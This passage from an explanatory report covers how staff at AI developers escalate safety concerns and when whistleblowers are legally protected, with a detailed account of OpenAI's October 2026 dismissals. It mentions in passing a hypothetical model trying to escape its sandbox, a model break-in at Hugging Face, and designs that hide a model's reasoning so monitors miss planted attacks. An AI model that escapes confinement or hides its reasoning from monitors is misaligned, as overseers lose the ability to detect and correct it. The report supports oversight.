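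If she reports the matter, her wording will affect what happens. If she says the lead deliberately ignored the 30-minute rule, she is alleging misconduct, which could lead to an investigation. If she says he made a poor judgement, compliance staff may find that the right person made the decision and close the case. Her best argument is that he decided without knowing about the earlier alert, because under the policy, reviewers check whether decision makers had enough information.

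Both routes are too slow for a live run. The Hugging Face break-in began on a Saturday and ended on the Monday. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days, so it could have met that target for a report made that Saturday by replying on Tuesday, the day after the break-in ended. There is no such target for safety concerns. The reviewer needs a second on-call person, outside the lead's team, who can pause the run while they compare the alerts.

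Whatever that person decides, the company should keep both alerts, the lead's explanation, the reviewer's objection in her own words, and the name and reasons of whoever settled the matter. The record should also state what new evidence would justify reopening the matter. The reviewer should be able to correct the account of her objection without having to agree with the outcome. Internal auditors could later check a sample of such cases.

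The lead may well have been right, but a year of records would show how often objections like hers are justified. If 5% were justified, a pause would be worthwhile under the earlier formula whenever it would avoid a loss of more than 20 times the cost of pausing.

### Whether internal chat already does the job

One reasonable objection to a more formal process is that staff at AI developers already argue about safety a great deal. An expert can see a message in a busy channel within minutes, whereas a form may go to someone who has never trained a model. OpenAI's policy recommends ordinary discussion first, because people need a lot of context to judge a safety concern.

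Staff also put informal pressure on executives. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, AI workers urged their companies' leaders to pause development, and Sam Altman told employees at a meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to The Irish Times.

But much of that discussion took place in encrypted chats and at private dinners, where it left no record for the company to act on. It was also largely about the pace of AI development, a concern many staff shared. A junior reviewer who thinks a particular lead closed an alert too soon is more alone, and may not want to say so in front of 200 colleagues. If nobody replies to a message in a channel, the person who posted it can't tell whether everyone disagrees, nobody read it, or someone has quietly started to investigate.

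People at OpenAI talked about what they saw in May, but this helped little because the leaders who handled the compromised server in July had not heard about it.

A developer could keep the chat and let staff turn any message into a tracked concern with one click. Each concern would get an owner and a deadline, and the owner would have to post the answer in the same channel. Staff who preferred not to object publicly could send the message to the employee concerns team instead. People would sometimes track trivial complaints, so the owner should be able to close these quickly with a one-line reason, which the person who raised the concern could challenge once.

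## Taking a concern outside the company

A reviewer who has raised a concern in every way her employer allows may still think the company is wrong to close her case and let the run continue. She can accept the decision or tell a regulator, an outside evaluator, a journalist or the public. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act, inside the organisation or outside it. How well the law protects her depends on what she reports and whom she tells.

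### Dangers that break no law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An employee who thinks a company is training a dangerous model too fast usually can't name a law it is breaking, unlike one who thinks a bank is falsifying its accounts.

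The letter made four requests of AI companies:

- Don't enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding money they have already earned.
- Set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Let staff raise such concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Don't retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about a risk after other routes have failed.

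The request about agreements and money came out of a dispute at OpenAI. The company had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he had nearly $2 million at stake. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that he had given up equity so he could criticise the company later.

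After Vox published the terms in May 2024, Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released most former staff from the promise. In July The Washington Post reported a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleging that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to get permission before giving information to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected staff who made such disclosures.

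Companies have met some of the four requests. OpenAI no longer uses the exit terms that Kokotajlo refused, though Meta has continued to enforce an agreement against a former employee who criticised it. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept anonymous reports, but neither lets staff choose freely which concerns to take to an independent organisation. Several employees have criticised the industry publicly and kept their jobs, which is some progress, but the dismissals of October 2026 put that progress in doubt. No leading developer is known to have promised not to punish staff who, as a last resort, publish confidential information.

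### What the law protects now

The most specific law in force is California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers companies that train the largest models. It forbids them from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger, or signing contracts that prevent such reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They would probably cover a member of the monitoring team, but might not cover an engineer who builds models and happens to see something alarming.

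The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Covered employees may also report that their company has violated SB 53.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must update the person who reported every month and send summaries to its officers and directors every quarter. The company must also remind staff of their rights each year. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed these reminders but found the protections inadequate overall.

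In the European Union, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects a much wider group, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. They may report to an authority without telling their employer first. They may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. Of the laws in the table, the directive comes closest to the last resort that the 2024 letter requested, but it protects only reports of breaches of EU law.

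| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or covered colleagues who can investigate | Lawsuit, court order and legal fees |
| California's general law (Labor Code 1102.5) | All employees | Suspected lawbreaking | Government, managers, or colleagues who can investigate | Lawsuit, and a penalty of up to $10,000 |
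| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Suspected lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors or public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay and sometimes punitive damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, applicants and former staff | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Employer or authorities, and the public in limited cases | Set by each country, but the employer must justify any dismissal |
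| UK Employment Rights Act | Workers | Suspected lawbreaking, or danger to anyone's health or safety | Employer or listed regulators, and others under stricter conditions | Compensation with no upper limit |

Once an employee in California shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, SB 53 requires the company to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps employees because employers seldom write down that they are punishing someone for a report.

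### Applying the law to one training run

Suppose the junior reviewer who saw a model try to leave its sandbox works in San Francisco. Her shift lead decided to close the alert, compliance staff backed that decision, and the run is continuing. She wants to tell the state attorney general.

SB 53 probably covers her job, but she may have trouble showing that the danger is large enough. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no known deaths and no known damage close to $1 billion, so expecting another incident of that size would probably not meet the law's threshold. She would have to explain why the same behaviour could lead to something far worse, such as an attack on hospitals or a power grid.

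She might do better to report that her employer broke its own safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, including for catastrophic risks from models they use internally. If the framework required a pause until someone had explained the alert, continuing the run could break the law, and she could report that without having to predict 50 deaths. A precise framework therefore protects employees better than a vague one, but this also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep it vague.

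A colleague in the company's New York office could rely on a lower standard, since state law there protects reports of a substantial and specific danger without setting a minimum number of deaths. A colleague in London would need to reasonably believe that the run was likely to endanger someone's health or safety, and that reporting it was in the public interest. The best argument for a colleague in Dublin would be that the company had broken the AI Act, but many of the Act's duties may not apply to a research model the company has never released.

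None of the US laws in the table would clearly protect her if she told a journalist or an outside evaluator. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives her immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity may not cover her if the run is dangerous but legal. She should consult her own lawyer before contacting anyone else, and avoid copying company files.

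### The proposed federal law

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close much of the gap that the 2024 letter described. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect staff who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the same standard has protected federal employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak.

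The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) would protect people who report to their employer or the government, and would stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. Its remedies include reinstatement and double back pay (Legisletter, *S. 1792*, 2026). Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in their paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, conclude that the bill already meets most requirements for strong legislation, but suggest changes to its scope, penalties, remedies and reporting channels.

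Congress had not passed the bill by early November 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the standalone bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

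The defence bill was still open on 1 December, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If the protections don't pass before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next one, when Democrats will control both chambers. That may help the protections, or it may only change which AI bills get attention.

Another bill could affect California's law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would move state safety rules for the most advanced models into federal law, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In November, one of its authors was reworking it to override only weaker state laws. It is unclear whether either version would affect SB 53's protections for employees.

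Transparency International U.S. (2025) argued in a letter to Congress that the whistleblower bill can fulfil its potential only if it is backed by meaningful AI laws. Protection from dismissal helps the reviewer, but it doesn't give the official who reads her report any power to stop a legal training run.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers say that was a pretext. The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

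All three had worked on keeping models' reasoning readable. Over the summer, staff at several AI companies discussed new model designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that developers agree to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. Balesni said he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing the proposal with Greenblatt.

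Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. Greenblatt also worked on the inquiry, and the two communicated through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company was investigating a leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt. About a week later OpenAI dismissed them.

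OpenAI has given few details. In its statement of 9 October, which Financial Express reproduces, it said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. It also said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and forgives mistakes made in good faith. According to KJZZ, the company told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

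The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its models think. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

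Wang's case is different. She said OpenAI told her the reason was repeated access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she later opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, but she did not publicly explain what it objected to.

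Outsiders still don't know what information the three allegedly mishandled, which rules they allegedly broke, or who gave The Information its story. Greenblatt denies leaking any confidential information to the publication. These questions are harder to settle because the disappearing messages may have contained evidence that would have cleared the researchers or supported the company. Korbak says such messages are standard security practice in Silicon Valley.

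The researchers have given a more detailed account than OpenAI, and no public evidence shows that any of them leaked a secret. But they have a stake in how people see the dispute, and OpenAI may be withholding details to protect its secrets or the privacy of its staff. Both accounts could also be partly true. A company can find a real breach of its rules and punish it harshly because the employee has been a nuisance. The best test would be a comparison with how OpenAI treated other employees who messaged outsiders on Signal, but OpenAI has not published that information.

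This was not the first such dispute at OpenAI. In April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and said her departure was unrelated to her objections. Because the facts of each case are private, these dismissals do not establish a pattern of retaliation. But staff who see them may reasonably worry that a small breach of the rules will be punished more harshly if they have also criticised the company.

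If the researchers sued under SB 53, their conversations with Greenblatt would do little to help them, because the law's list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators. Their warnings to managers might be protected if they reasonably believed that hidden reasoning posed a catastrophic risk. They would also have to show that the law covered their jobs and that the warnings contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway, and might have to reveal what its investigation found.

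In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three asked the company not to use their dismissal as an excuse to abandon outside evaluators. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also wanted open dialogue between OpenAI's researchers and other safety experts. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Its November agreements with evaluators show that it did not end those partnerships, but the limits on Apollo's conversations with staff are hard to reconcile with open dialogue.

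### When the safety concern is itself a trade secret

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. Companies usually separate a safety concern from a trade secret, for example by removing the design details from a report on a model's misbehaviour. This is much harder when the design itself is the concern. For example, a new architecture, or basic design, might be worth billions of dollars because it lets the model reason better, but also be dangerous because monitors can no longer read that reasoning.

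An outside evaluator may not need to know how such a design works to understand why it is a concern. An employee could tell her, to use invented figures, that the new model writes down a tenth as much reasoning as the last one, and that the monitor now misses half of the planted attacks it used to catch. A rival who heard this would not learn how to build the model, but might guess that a new approach had worked.

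Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. A workable set might divide information like this:

| Information | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| What a model did and how staff responded | Staff may discuss it privately with any evaluator under contract |
| How a design affects monitoring | The same, but without details that explain how the design works |
| How the design works | Only with named evaluators, on company premises, after written approval |
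| Passwords, customer data and the model itself | Never through this route |

The rules should also specify which messaging services staff may use and how long they must keep messages. A company that wants to ban disappearing messages should provide another private channel, because employees won't speak freely on a channel their managers can read. If an employee needs approval for a conversation, a named person should give or refuse it in writing within two working days. Refusals should go to the board's safety committee, so that managers can't quietly block awkward conversations.

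An employee who accidentally reveals a secret and promptly reports it should not lose her job. If the company suspects deliberate misconduct, it should tell the employee in writing which rule it believes she broke and let her reply to someone outside her management chain before it decides. At OpenAI, this would have let the company show that it applied an existing rule and let the researchers answer a specific charge.

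### How often people go outside, and what happens to them

Most people who report misconduct start inside their organisation. The Ethics Resource Center, a US non-profit, found in *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012) that 18% of employees who reported misconduct ever took it outside the company. Of those, 84% had tried inside first, so only about 3% of all who reported went outside first. The survey covered ordinary workplaces and any kind of misconduct, so it may not describe AI researchers, who have friends at rival companies and evaluators. But it gives employers little reason to assume that staff will stop using internal channels if outside reports are protected.

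Estimates of retaliation vary widely. In the center's surveys, 22% of US employees who had reported misconduct in 2011 said they had suffered retaliation. Its successor, the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, put the figure at 79% in 2020. Retaliation itself probably did not increase that much in nine years, so some of the rise may come from changes in the surveys or in what people count as retaliation. The answers are also self-reported, and employees can't always know why they received a poor review.

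People who expose serious fraud seem to do worse. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the identified employees who had revealed a fraud, 82% said they had been dismissed, had left under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. These were large public scandals, so the figure is weak evidence of what happens to someone who privately contacts a regulator.

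### Whether protection and rewards produce useful reports

The same study offers evidence on financial rewards. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. This law matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The size of the gap suggests that money brings some people forward, although healthcare differs from other industries in many other ways.

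*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, is better evidence on the quality of reports. It compares periods and places in which court rulings had made rewards under the False Claims Act more or less attractive. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, and a larger share of them settled. That share would probably have fallen if rewards had mainly attracted people with weak claims.

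Legal protection by itself has had more mixed results. In *Whistleblower Protection: Theory and Experimental Evidence* (2020), Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider had participants play employees, managers and prosecutors in a laboratory game. When employees were protected merely for claiming to believe that their manager had done wrong, they made more true reports but also more false ones. The false reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate, which weakened the deterrent against wrongdoing. Requiring evidence of wrongdoing for protection reduced these problems.

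SB 53 and the federal bill fall between the two versions in the game because they protect employees who have a reasonable belief, even if it turns out to be wrong. That seems a sensible standard for an unexplained alert, since almost no one would report one if the law protected only people who turned out to be right. The experiment still suggests that protection is of little use if whoever receives the reports lacks the time or expertise to sort them.

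Whistleblower rewards would be harder to design for AI safety. The False Claims Act and the SEC's programme pay a share of the money the government recovers, but a warning about a legal training run might not lead to any fine. The federal AI bill offers no rewards. A developer planning to sell shares might fall under the SEC's programme if it misled investors about safety, so some AI staff may already have a financial reason to report.

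### The case against wide disclosure

A leak can make AI more dangerous. If an employee publishes a flaw in a sandbox before the company has fixed it, she may help an attacker or even another model. If she reveals a design that improves performance by hiding a model's reasoning, rivals may copy it. After The Information's article on Astra, Pachocki warned that this could lead to an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI also has reason to worry about spies. The Free Press Journal reports that a man was arrested for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at the company, weeks before details of the dismissals emerged.

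Leaks can also damage the monitoring they are meant to improve. Executives who expect every disagreement to reach a reporter may share information with fewer people. A junior reviewer who has seen one alert would then be less likely to see a second one that makes the first alarming.

An employee may also be wrong, because she sees only part of the evidence. A public accusation is hard to withdraw if the model turns out to have done nothing unusual. After several mistaken alarms, the public and officials might ignore a correct one.

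These are good reasons to limit what employees publish, but much weaker reasons to stop them from reporting confidentially to a regulator or an evaluator under contract. An official can check a mistaken alarm without ruining anyone's reputation. Checking may also cost little. If each report took $50,000 of staff time to examine and only one in 20 was justified, the government would spend $1 million for each justified report. By the formula for pausing a run, checking reports would be worthwhile if the early warning from a justified one avoided an average loss of more than $1 million.

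Public disclosure is harder to justify, but a complete ban would let the company and the regulator both ignore a danger. The EU's conditions are a reasonable compromise. An employee may go public if the authorities have had time to act and haven't, or if the danger is too urgent to wait for them. She should still leave out anything that would help someone copy the model or break into the company.
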